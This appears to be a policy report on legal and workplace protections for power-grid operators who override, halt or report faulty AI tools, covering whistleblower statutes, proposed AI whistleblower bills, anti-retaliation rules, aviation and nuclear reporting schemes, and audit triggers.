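American Electric Power, the company in the Kenzie Creek event, has also defended a section 211 case about a technical disagreement. Mary Ma, an engineer there for eleven years, filed an internal safety complaint in 2010. When the company later had to fix a technical problem, it chose a solution she had not supported. She called it unsafe, refused to work on it and lost her job.

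The trial court found that Ma's complaint and her opposition to the fix were both protected and had contributed to her dismissal. She still lost, because the court found that the company would have dismissed her anyway for how she treated colleagues. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld that finding in *Ma v. American Electric Power, Inc* (2016). Several managers had given consistent testimony about her conduct, and the judges thought her aggressive tone had caused the trouble more than her objections had.

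The court also repeated the rule that an employer loses if it can't separate its lawful motive from its unlawful one. American Electric Power could separate them because it had a record of meetings, a formal discipline order and mandatory counselling before the final refusal. A company that first recorded a problem with an operator the week after an override would find this much harder.

An operator is better protected if the objection is short and factual. "The crew says breaker 12 is open and this plan needs it closed" gives no one a reason to complain about tone. But people who are sure that something is dangerous are often unpleasant about it, so a company rule that protects only courteous dissent will fail to protect some of them.

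A second limit concerns causation. Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects Chain-of-Events Theory of Causation in Whistleblower Cases* (2020) reports on a railway case decided under the same "contributing factor" standard. The court rejected the argument that a protected act contributes to a punishment merely because it began the chain of events that led to it. Suppose an override triggers a review, the review finds that the operator was late with an unrelated log entry, and the company disciplines the operator for the entry. The operator wouldn't win the case just by showing that nobody would have found the late entry without the override.

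Legal remedies are also slow. Ma wrote her complaint in 2010, and the appeal court ruled in May 2016. A remedy that could take six years is unlikely to offer much reassurance to an operator who has seven minutes to decide.

### Grid workers outside nuclear power

No federal statute appears to protect people specifically for raising concerns about grid reliability. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to create such a protection in 2020 with an amendment to an energy bill. He told the Senate that grid workers had "patchy coverage" and described a power company employee who was reportedly fired after warning that new equipment could start wildfires. The amendment would have let such workers complain to the Secretary of Labor. Congress didn't enact it, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Utility Sector Whistleblower FAQ* still urges Congress to protect grid whistleblowers.

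Employees of private grid companies therefore have to fit their concern into a law written for another purpose. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects reports of hazards to workers. It would cover an operator who warns that an automated switching plan could energise a line while a crew is working on it, but a warning that the same plan could black out a hospital is much harder to bring under the act. Broadly, the act protects refusals only where the employee reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to use normal channels. The employee has 30 days to complain, compared with 180 under section 211.

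Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a securities law, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on investors. It might cover an engineer who reports that the company is telling shareholders its AI tool is reliable while hiding a record of failures. Many utilities are subsidiaries of a listed parent, and employees of private subsidiaries often went unprotected until Congress amended the law in 2010. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under section 806 were dismissed, many because the employee worked for such a subsidiary.

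State law varies. California's Labor Code offers broader protection than most federal statutes because it covers employees who refuse to take part in a violation of law as well as those who report one. An operator who refused a manager's order to keep a line above its limit past the legal deadline could probably rely on it. The state's newer AI safety law is no substitute because it covers the developers of the most powerful models, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. Every state also has a utility commission, and many accept reports of misconduct. San Diego Gas and Electric agreed in a 2021 settlement to tell all its employees about their whistleblower rights, and other companies could do the same voluntarily.

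Public employees can have stronger protection. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that generates and transmits power across much of the American Southeast. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection* explains that TVA employees may disclose a violation of any law, rule or regulation, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can tell a supervisor, any manager or the inspector general. If they suffer reprisals, they can go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that can prosecute the case. Federal employees are also protected when they refuse an order that would require them to break the law.

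That wording easily covers a report that an AI tool endangers the grid. A TVA system operator who makes such a report therefore has federal protection that an operator in the same job at a neighboring private company may lack. Employees of TVA's contractors fall under other statutes, such as section 211 if they work on nuclear projects. Protection for employees of city-owned utilities depends largely on state law.

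### The American AI bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, would fill part of the gap. Its definition of an employer includes anyone who pays for work and is engaged in commerce or in an industry affecting commerce. The bill would therefore cover a private utility that buys an AI tool but has never trained a model, although commentary tends to present it as a law for AI companies.

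The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which can take two forms. The first is a breach of federal law, including rules and regulations, related to the development, deployment or use of AI. Following an AI tool's advice and exceeding an operating limit for longer than NERC's standards allow would probably count. The second is a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety. An operator who had reported three times, without result, that a tool was showing the wrong breaker positions could rely on this second form.

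The operator could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to fix the problem, a regulator or Congress. FERC is clearly a regulator, but NERC is a private corporation, so a report made only to NERC might not qualify. An employee who won their case would get their job back with double back pay.

But S. 1792 protects people for giving information, and an override by itself doesn't give any. A company could accept that the operator's report was protected and still discipline them for cutting off customers an hour before they made it. Operators might gain some protection by sending the one-line log entry to somebody with authority to correct the tool, because the entry might then count as a report. The employer could still argue that it was punishing the override rather than the report.

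Section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that two members of the U.S. House of Representatives released in June 2026, uses nearly the same definition of an employer. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) correctly advises that most companies using AI fall outside the draft's requirements for frontier developers, but a utility that relied on this advice could overlook section 113.

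The draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only and drops the second form, but it adds any disclosure or conduct protected under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees. Those paragraphs cover substantial dangers to public safety and refusals to obey illegal orders, so the cross-reference may restore what the definition leaves out and add protection for refusals. It is unclear how a court would apply rules about federal personnel to a private control room. Even if a court read the cross-reference generously, declining a software recommendation would not count as refusing an order unless a manager had told the operator to accept it.

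Gitau and colleagues, who work at two organisations concerned with AI risk and whistleblowing, propose amendments to the Senate bill. They would delete the words about a failure to respond appropriately, since an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. They would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI law, and protect people who refuse a directive they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. If an employer took action against someone within 90 days of a protected act, the law would presume retaliation until the employer showed otherwise.

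The last proposal addresses the difficulty of proving retaliation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right. None of the amendments would protect an operator who overrides a tool on reasonable grounds and turns out to be mistaken.

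None of this is law yet. S. 1792 was still pending in early November, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House draft has been split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of them had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for frontier models, was pending in another committee. Anyone relying on section 113 would need to check which bill, if any, now contains it.

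Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of Grassley's five co-sponsors are Democrats, so the idea may well survive the change in control.

### The European rules on reporting

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including nuclear safety and the security of network and information systems, but not the operation of the electricity grid as such. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that act, so a control room employee in the EU who reports one is protected, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

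If the duties on high-risk systems remain delayed, a grid company that gives its operators no authority to stop a tool isn't yet infringing Article 26, so operators have no breach of that article to report. National laws may go further than the directive, and several do.

The directive's treatment of retaliation is worth copying even where the law does not require it. Its examples of retaliation include negative appraisals, transfers of duties and changes in working hours. Once an employee shows that they reported and then suffered a detriment, a court must presume that the report caused the detriment unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. But the directive covers reporting and, like American law, leaves the override itself to the employer's own rules.

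### Just culture and its missing category

Companies that write such rules usually start from just culture, an approach that spread from aviation to health care and other industries. It judges people by their behavior rather than the outcome. A common version has three categories. Someone who makes an honest slip, such as selecting the wrong breaker, gets support. Someone who drifts into a risky habit, such as skipping a check that everyone skips, gets coaching, and the employer removes whatever encouraged the habit. Discipline is reserved for recklessness, knowingly taking a serious risk without justification.

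A reasoned override that proves wrong doesn't fit any of these three categories. The operator made a judgement on incomplete information, as the job requires, and neither slipped nor was careless. A reviewer will be tempted to choose the second category, because most people don't reject the tool's advice. The company should add a fourth category for reasoned disagreement, with no consequences for the operator.

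The second category does fit some operators who follow bad advice. If they have stopped checking the advice because a manager wants a higher usage rate, coaching them without changing the target would be unfair and would probably fail.

Reviewers often decide between categories with the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense.

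The usual form of the test has a serious flaw in disputes with software, since it can turn automation bias into a standard of conduct. Suppose only one operator in five would have rejected a particular recommendation, because most trust the tool. If a company asks three colleagues what they would have done and goes by the majority, the chance that at least two would have overridden it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The company would excuse nearly everyone who followed the tool and blame nearly everyone who didn't.

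A better question, from OSHA's guidance, is whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have shared the operator's belief. Colleagues can answer yes even if they would have chosen differently. They should review the displays, calls and timing as the operator experienced them, and answer before they learn the outcome, because people who know that a blackout followed find it very hard to imagine not expecting it.

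### Who has to prove what, and for how long

Most retaliation is subtler than dismissal. An operator who halted an expensive tool may get more night shifts, lose overtime, stop being asked to train new staff, or be called "inflexible" in an appraisal. These changes usually have innocent explanations, so a rule that makes the employee prove a manager's motive will rarely help. The company holds the rotas, messages and appraisal drafts, so it should have to show that it would have made the same decision if the operator had not halted the tool.

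The 90-day review period in the proposed amendment would be too short to protect operators. Appraisals are usually annual, so an override in February may not count against an operator until December. A twelve-month period would cover the full appraisal cycle. During that period, someone outside the operator's line of management should approve any adverse decision about them before it takes effect. In a small company, the approver might have to be a board member or someone from a neighbouring utility.

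The review will delay some legitimate decisions, and an operator who expects a bad appraisal might reject a recommendation just to gain a year's protection. The reviewer can address this by approving decisions that have a documented history, which is how American Electric Power won its case. A company must also be able to take an operator off the desk immediately if they seem unfit to work, and it can do so on full pay until the reviewer has considered the removal.

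A union agreement can make these promises enforceable. An outside arbitrator can hear a grievance within months, and letting staff choose shifts by seniority makes it harder for a resentful manager to punish an operator through the rota. Some American employers have argued that dispatchers are supervisors, whom federal labour law doesn't protect when they organise, so operators in some control rooms may not be protected. Without a union, the company can put the promises into employment contracts, since a handbook policy may not bind it.

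Operators will judge the rule by what happened to the last person who relied on it. Suppose a needless override leaves an operator 1 unit worse off when the company keeps its promise and 10 units worse off when it doesn't. If the company keeps its promise nine times in ten, the average loss is 1.9 units. With the loss from following a bad recommendation still at 12, the threshold for overriding rises from 8% to about 14%. But if the broken promise is the only case operators have heard of, they may expect to lose the full 10, which returns the threshold to 45%. One operator's shift assignments seldom prove punishment, though a pattern may show up in statistics covering many operators.

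### Whether protection excuses recklessness

Managers commonly object that a rule like this would let careless operators black out customers and escape punishment by claiming they had doubts. The objection has some force, because the statement of authority requires only reasonable doubt, almost anyone can find a reason for doubt afterwards, and the customers who lose power have had no say.

The rule covers only reasoned disagreement. At the time, the operator must have had a reason for doubt that colleagues recognise as possible. Under the procedure, the operator states it aloud and then records it in the log. A reason such as "The crew reports breaker 12 open" can be checked against the recording of a telephone call. General distrust, such as "I never trust that thing", doesn't qualify because it isn't a reason about the grid. The rule doesn't protect an operator who knowingly ignores a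 serious danger or falsifies the log.

The rule is harder to apply to an honest operator with poor judgement, who has a plausible reason for every override but is wrong far more often than colleagues. The company can't leave that person at the desk indefinitely, but removing them over a string of protected overrides would teach everyone else to keep quiet. The best solution is to test competence separately, using the same simulator drills for all operators, and to retrain anyone who does badly while keeping them on full pay. This is slower than discipline, and customers will be affected by some bad overrides in the meantime.

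An employer's promise of protection does not bind NERC. NERC imposes its penalties on companies, but it can withdraw an operator's certificate for serious misconduct.

### A rule and three cases

A company could adopt the following rule alongside its statement of authority:

> The company will not penalise anyone, formally or informally, for questioning, overriding or halting an automated system, for following its advice, or for reporting a concern about it. This applies if they acted honestly and a competent colleague with the same information could have shared their view, even if they were wrong and customers lost power. It does not protect anyone who knowingly ignored a serious danger or falsified a record. For twelve months afterwards, any adverse decision about that person's pay, shifts, duties, appraisal or employment needs approval from a reviewer outside their line of management.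 The reviewer will refuse unless the company shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. The company may take a person off duty immediately and may require retraining, both on full pay. Either side may appeal the reviewer's decision to an independent arbitrator.

The first case is an override that proved wrong. Suppose, in the overloaded-line example, the operator can't reach anyone else to check the crew's report, so they reject the switching plan and shed load for an hour. They later learn that the crew was at breaker 21, not breaker 12, and that the tool's plan would have worked, so customers lost about 40 megawatt-hours unnecessarily.

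The rule protects this operator completely. Colleagues who see only the crew's call, the model and the time available would readily share the doubt. The company can't record the override as a mistake in the operator's appraisal, and it should focus on how crews identify breakers. If the operator could have telephoned a neighbouring control room and didn't think of it, a trainer can go over that with them, but nobody may record it as discipline.

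In the second case, an operator halts a tool overnight after two bad recommendations, and buying power without it costs an extra $60,000. Seven months later her manager doubles her night shifts, explaining that two people have left. A 90-day presumption would already have expired. Under the rule, the manager needs the reviewer's approval before the new rota starts. If he can show that everyone with her qualifications got the same increase, the rota goes ahead. If her nights doubled while those of similar colleagues hardly changed, he needs a much better explanation than the vacancies. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she keeps her old shifts, because he has to prove his case.

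In the third case, a tool recommends shedding load, and the operator suspects that a faulty meter is exaggerating the overload. He asks for a second reading. A separate meter at the other end of the line confirms the overload, and so does the reliability coordinator from its own measurements. He says the tool always exaggerates and still refuses to shed load, and the line fails.

The rule protects his first doubt and the minutes he spent checking it, but not the refusal that followed, for the same reason the worker in the dust example lost protection once the air samples came back clean. The company may discipline him, and its letter should cite the two confirmations and the time he received them, so that nobody in the control room thinks he was punished for asking. If the reviewer finds that the second reading went to another desk and never reached him, the company should treat him like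 the operator in the first case.

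## Reporting a faulty system after the shift

After an operator rejects a bad recommendation at night, the day shift will use the same tool, probably with the same fault. If the operator halted the tool, somebody has to decide when to restart it. A one-line log entry isn't enough in either case. The operator has to report the fault, and the company has to make somebody responsible for responding to the report.

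### From a doubt to a decision

A report should state the time, the tool and function, what the tool recommended or did, what contradicted it, what the operator did, and whether the fault may still be present. It should also say who may know the operator's name. For the overloaded line, this would be enough:

> At 14:00 the switching tool recommended opening a breaker. Its model showed breaker 12 closed, but the crew told me by phone that it was open. I rejected the plan, shed 40 MW and halted the switching function. As far as I know, nobody has corrected the model. You may give the engineers my name, but please don't give it to my managers.

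Operators needn't explain the cause, because looking for it would delay the report.

| Step | Who acts | Proposed limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Operator | End of the shift | The next shift uses the same tool, and the computer may overwrite the inputs |
| Acknowledgement | Duty engineer outside the tool's team | One hour | An operator who hears nothing can still call somebody else |
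| Triage and interim decision | The same engineer | 12 hours | The fault may recur on the next shift |
| Written answer | Head of reliability | 15 business days | Engineers need time to rerun the tool and question the vendor |
| Request for appeal | Operator | 15 business days after the answer | Shift workers may be away for a week or more |
| Appeal decision | Panel outside the operating line | 20 business days | Panel members have to read the evidence and interview people |

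The duty engineer must not be one of the tool's owners, meaning the people who chose it, maintain it or have a target for its use. The owners can explain how the tool works, but they shouldn't decide whether it keeps running.

The interim decision is to keep, restrict or suspend the tool, and the engineer will usually have to make it before anyone knows whether the report is right. Suppose the tool makes 20 recommendations a day, there is a 30% chance that the reported fault is real, and a real fault would spoil one recommendation in 50. If operators accept a quarter of the bad ones, and each costs customers 1,200 MWh as in the overloaded-line example, leaving the tool unrestricted costs an average of

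20 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,200 = 36 MWh a day.

The engineer could instead require operators to confirm breaker positions from a separate source before accepting any recommendation. Each check takes three minutes, which adds up to an hour of staff time a day, and the checks should prevent most of the loss. So a restriction can be worthwhile even when the report is probably mistaken. Suspension makes more sense if operators have no time to check or the tool acts without them. If nobody decides within 12 hours, the restriction should apply automatically, because otherwise a slow reply has the same effect as a decision to keep the tool.

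The written answer should give the finding, the evidence and any change the company will make. If the engineers find that the crew was at breaker 21, the answer should tell the operator how they know.

An operator who disagrees with the answer to their report can appeal to a panel of three, for example an engineer from another department, someone from a neighbouring utility, and someone from a list the operator supplied. The panel should report to the board rather than the head of operations. It should have the power to keep a restriction on the tool in place while the board decides whether to replace it.

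### An outside host in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists because a safety warning reached only one airline. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. They told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). About six weeks later, a TWA flight crashed on the same approach, killing all 92 people aboard.

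The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over running it the next year. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish pilots would discourage them from trusting it. The FAA still pays for the programme and provides immunity for pilots who report.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. It also removes all identifying details and destroys the original. Analysts can therefore ask questions while they need to, and NASA keeps no record of the reporter's name afterwards. The FAA may not seek the identity of anyone involved in a report.

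The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or certificate suspension on four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation in the previous five years. The reporter must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

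A grid scheme shouldn't copy those conditions unchanged. An override is deliberate, so an operator who broke a rule by overriding a tool in good faith would fail the first condition. If the scheme treated a blackout as an accident, the operators with the most to report would fail the second. Immunity for control room operators would have to cover deliberate decisions made on reasonable grounds.

Air traffic controllers are a closer parallel to system operators than pilots are. The ASRS waiver doesn't apply to them, but they have had their own programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, reported that controllers filed far more voluntary reports under it than before, and that ASRS officials found the reports more candid and detailed. This suggests that a scheme designed for one profession can get reports from people who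 largely ignored a general one, although immunity was only one of the programme's features.

The ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing its total to 2,068,784 by the end of that year. From these, its staff had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The ASRS can't order anyone to fix a problem, but an alert often leads to a correction. In one case from 2023, pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the responsible FAA office agreed to correct them.

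AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called its 2023 numbers a sign of a healthy safety culture. The numbers could equally result from more flying or more hazards. The alerts and corrections are better evidence that the scheme is useful, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The ASRS gives a reporter proof of filing but doesn't promise a reasoned decision. The NRC promises one to employees and contractors who challenge an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. On the form described by NRC (2023), they state the position, their objection, its importance for safety, the consequences of ignoring it and possible alternatives.

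A programme manager aims to screen the form within ten business days. A panel, normally of three people, then reviews the objection, and the employee who filed it can suggest members. The chair can't be the employee's immediate or second-line supervisor, and as far as possible the panel excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position. Before the review, the panel asks the employee to agree to a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the employee's question with an easier one. The employee's qualifications and motives are not supposed to affect the review.

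A senior manager makes the decision and must explain it in writing, but doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. Employees can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for some offices, to the commission itself. Contractors can't appeal, but a grid company should let them, since a contractor may know more about an AI tool than anyone on the company's staff.

The procedure has been slow. The goal in 2023 was 135 business days (more than six months) for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) had already collected more than 400 concerns about this procedure and a related one for draft documents. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others.

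In March 2026 the NRC cut its goal for deciding an objection to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks objections by safety importance, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees reviewers from other work. Objections to draft documents had historically taken 59 business days, and two pilot cases of this kind took an average of 7.5. Nobody has yet shown that a review of an established position can be as quick and still thorough. The 15 business days proposed for a grid company's written answer fall within the NRC's new range, and the 12-hour interim decision makes the wait less dangerous.

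NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less. Colleagues may settle most disagreements informally, but fear also plays a part. An internal study released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports a 2015 survey in which about 62% of employees were willing to use the procedures. About 15% were not, and 82% of that group, or roughly one in eight of all employees, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. According to the study, auditors in 2010 found several employees whose appraisal scores fell in the rating period after they objected to a draft, but couldn't establish that the objections were the cause.

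The NRC's reprisal study found that the data did not conclusively show a chilled work environment, the nuclear industry's term for a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, argues that the data did show one, because the NRC defines such an environment by what employees perceive. Lochbaum has the better argument under that definition, though perceptions can't show how often managers retaliated. Perceptions still matter to a company setting up a similar procedure, because they determine whether anyone uses it.

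### Employee-concerns programmes

Staff at nuclear plants can take a problem to an employee-concerns programme if they don't want to tell their manager. The NRC expects plant owners to maintain a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns. It suggests such a programme as one way to do this but doesn't require it, and accepts that a programme outside normal management may be impractical for a small company.

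The *Employee Concerns Program* at BHI Energy, a nuclear contractor, accepts anonymous concerns from any employee who supports its nuclear business, whether or not the concerns prove valid. Another company's *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program* shares an office with the staff who oversee safety culture, which could help the office notice when several complaints involve the same manager or tool. Companies rarely publish how many concerns they receive or how they resolve them, so outsiders can't easily judge whether these programmes work.

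Outside inspection probably contributes a good deal to any success that nuclear plants' concerns offices have. NRC inspectors check how well a plant corrects its problems and whether staff can raise them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), when workers allege retaliation or tell inspectors that they are reluctant to report problems, the NRC warns the owner that a chilled environment may exist, which prompts the owner to act. No NERC standard sets up comparable inspections of control rooms. A grid company that opened a concerns office would therefore have to arrange its own outside check, for example by asking a neighbouring utility to interview its operators every year.

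### Sharing faults between companies

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI suggests that vendors share faults in their products through a third party, in a scheme similar to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The case for this is strong because many companies may run the same product. A fault that occurs once every two years at each of 20 utilities looks like a one-off to any one of them, but occurs ten times a year across the group.

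NERC already does something similar for grid events. Its lessons-learned programme publishes short accounts of what failed, how the company responded and what others should do, without naming the company. The programme published both the case of measurements that stopped updating and the case of one software update that disabled two control centres. NERC can also send alerts to the industry and require companies to respond to the more serious ones.

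A lessons-learned account normally starts with an event on the grid. If an operator spots a bad recommendation and rejects it, there may be no event to describe, even though the same fault could cause a blackout elsewhere. Companies also choose whether to contribute, and their accounts can take months to appear. A vendor scheme would need to accept near misses and send urgent warnings within days.

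The reporting system would also need to give vendors a reason to take part. Pilots report to the ASRS partly because the FAA agrees not to impose penalties that it otherwise could. NERC can't offer software vendors the same deal because it has no power to penalise them, but buyers could make participation a condition of purchase. The system's host should be separate from NERC's enforcement staff, for the same reason that the FAA handed its programme to NASA. A suitable host might be a national laboratory or the information-sharing centre for security threats that NERC already runs separately from enforcement.

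Large companies could also set up their own reporting programmes. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes programmes that individual airlines run under an agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA that gives limited immunity. These programmes collect details about the airline that its staff might not send to a national scheme.

### Hotlines and regulators

An operator can report a faulty system outside the company if the company ignores an internal report or if nobody inside seems safe to tell. NERC's *Compliance Investigations* says that NERC investigators handle all complaints it receives about violations of reliability standards, and that investigations are not public. The regional bodies can follow up on complaints, and MRO's *Complaints* gives a spot check as an example.

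Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, runs an *Ethics and Compliance Hotline* that also covers state reliability rules and accepts anonymous reports. The reporter receives a code and can use it after four or five business days to check for questions or feedback. If the reporter asks, Texas RE and NERC will withhold their name from the company. Texas RE warns people not to use the hotline for emergencies.

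These channels are poorly suited to reporting a faulty AI tool. ReliabilityFirst's *Submit a Complaint* describes a complaint as an allegation that an organisation has violated a standard. If a tool keeps giving bad advice and operators keep catching it, the company may not have violated any standard. A complaint is stronger if the tool's errors have affected a required assessment or pushed a line past its limit for too long.

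Staff at FERC's enforcement hotline can answer questions, give informal opinions that don't bind the commission, and try to settle disputes without a formal case. They treat what they receive as non-public. State utility commissions can investigate the companies they regulate and, depending on state law, order changes or refuse to let a company charge customers for a bad tool. Their confidentiality rules vary, and many have little authority over city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Staff at federal grid organisations such as the Bonneville Power Administration can use the Department of Energy inspector general's confidential hotline.

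In the European Union, anyone who believes that a company has infringed the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can investigate and order the company to correct or withdraw a system. Under the Whistleblower Directive, authorities that receive protected reports must generally acknowledge them within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They need the reporter's consent to reveal their identity, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case.

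None of these bodies can act before the next shift, so an operator should normally tell the company as well. The National Whistleblower Center advises people to consult a lawyer before using their employer's hotline. This is sensible for someone alleging fraud, but an operator who has just seen a wrong breaker position should tell the engineers immediately.

### Obstacles and what they cost to remove

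In a crew of five, removing the reporter's name does little to hide who they are, because the rota shows who was on duty and perhaps only one of them worked at the desk involved. The NRC had a similar problem with its reprisal study. It blacked out survey answers from the few people who had filed differing opinions, but Lochbaum obtained an unredacted page and worked out that nine people had probably answered in 2013 and possibly only one in 2016.

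An outside host can make the reporter harder to identify by publishing only the month of the event. If a company has five crews of five, this raises the number of possible reporters from 5 to 25, and combining reports from ten such companies raises it to 250. But engineers need the exact time to find the inputs behind the recommendation. At ten recommendations a shift and two shifts a day, they would have about 600 to search in a month. The tool could instead save its inputs and send a record to the duty engineer whenever anyone rejects or questions a recommendation. Operators would still be identifiable, but the records would be routine, so nobody would stand out for having filed one. However, there would be more records to sort.

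The NRC also lets a manager file on behalf of an employee who wants to stay anonymous. It warns that this may not always protect the employee's identity, and a company that offers the same service should give employees the same warning.

A report may also reveal that the company broke a rule, for instance by following the tool and staying over a limit for too long. The company can't promise to keep the violation secret, because it has to answer truthfully when NERC asks about its compliance, and NERC gives credit for violations that companies report themselves. The company can promise not to punish the operator, and it can describe the violation to NERC without naming anyone unless NERC asks. It may still have to pay a penalty, so its managers have a reason to discourage reports. NERC and FERC could weaken that reason by waiving penalties for violations that come to light through a prompt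 fault report. The waiver should exclude repeated violations, or a company could keep using a bad tool without risking a fine.

Vendor contracts often treat a product's faults as confidential. The National Whistleblower Center points out that a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop anyone from reporting unlawful conduct to a regulator. But many faults involve nothing unlawful, so the contract should allow the buyer to share them with neighbouring control rooms, the reliability coordinator and an outside host. The NRC offers a partial precedent, since it writes its differing-opinion procedure into certain contracts and can pay contractors for time spent preparing an opinion. A vendor may charge more for a fault-sharing clause or refuse it to a small utility, so small utilities would do better to negotiate together. Reports also need a security check before they leave the company, because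 details of a fault could help an attacker, and the check will delay some warnings.

A scheme that welcomes doubtful reports will receive many that reveal no fault. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that about ten part-time experts read every ASRS report within three days but could fully process only 20%, on funding that had not risen since 1997. A grid scheme could afford to work the same way, reading every report and investigating about a fifth. If 20 companies each sent 15 reports a month, two analysts spending 15 minutes each on every report would need 150 hours a month, about one full-time job. At ten hours per investigation, investigating all 300 reports would take 3,000 hours, or 19 jobs, while investigating a fifth of them would take about four.

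Analysts will sometimes set aside a report that mattered. If two analysts each miss one serious report in ten and either can send a report forward, both would miss only one in a hundred, provided their mistakes were independent. The true figure is probably higher because they read the same text. Repeated reports give analysts another chance to catch the fault. The NRC now checks for repeated issues to avoid duplicating work, but with an AI tool, a third report of the same wrong breaker position may mean that the first repair failed. Analysts should link such reports and move them up the queue.

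## Opening an audit: independence and evidence

The engineer who handles a fault report has to decide quickly whether the tool can keep running. An audit takes longer, but some of the records it depends on disappear within minutes. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which events trigger an audit, who leads it and what the control room saves.

### When to audit

A large outage is the obvious trigger for an audit. If an AI tool produced any output about the affected area in the hour before the outage, the company should audit the tool's part in it, even if nobody thinks the output mattered. Otherwise, someone has to decide that the tool was irrelevant before anyone has looked at its records.

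Near misses should also trigger an audit. A near miss here means a bad output that an operator rejected, or one that took effect but did no harm because the grid had margin to spare. Every halt should trigger an audit, even one that proves unnecessary, because if managers choose which halts to examine, the operator concerned will reasonably take the audit as an accusation. An override needs an audit only when someone disputes it, such as a manager who thinks it was needless or an operator who says a manager pressured them. For other overrides, the log entry is enough.

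All these triggers select failures and disputes, which can mislead auditors about what is normal. Suppose auditors study ten bad recommendations that operators accepted, and find that eight were accepted within ten seconds. Whether haste is a likely cause depends on how often operators accept good recommendations that quickly. If they accept 80% of good recommendations just as fast, the operators in these cases acted as usual, and retraining them would change little. If the usual share is 20%, haste is a much more likely cause. Auditors can only learn the usual share from a random sample of accepted recommendations.

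A random sample is a poor way to find errors. A tool that makes 20 recommendations a day and is wrong once in 500 times produces about 15 bad ones a year. If operators accept a quarter of those, about four get through among some 7,300 recommendations. Auditors who examine five accepted recommendations a week, or 260 a year, have roughly a one in eight chance of seeing any of the four. From the same 260, they could estimate the share of recommendations that operators check to within about six percentage points. To find errors, auditors can add cases from unusual conditions, such as storms or the hour after a crew changes the network, and exclude them from the estimate of normal behaviour.

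A computer should draw the sample, so that nobody in the control room chooses it. Routine sampling also makes an audit reflect less badly on whoever is on shift, because everyone's decisions are eventually audited.

### What existing inquiries would catch

NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) sorts grid events into five categories by their effect. Category 1 includes the failure or misoperation of a remedial action scheme. It also includes a loss of monitoring or control that significantly affects operating decisions for at least 30 minutes. Unacceptable state estimator or contingency analysis results can count as such a loss. Category 2 includes an unintended loss of at least 300 megawatts of firm load for more than 15 minutes, and any violation of an interconnection reliability operating limit for longer than Tv. Category 3 starts at an unintended loss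 of 2,000 megawatts and Category 5 at 10,000.

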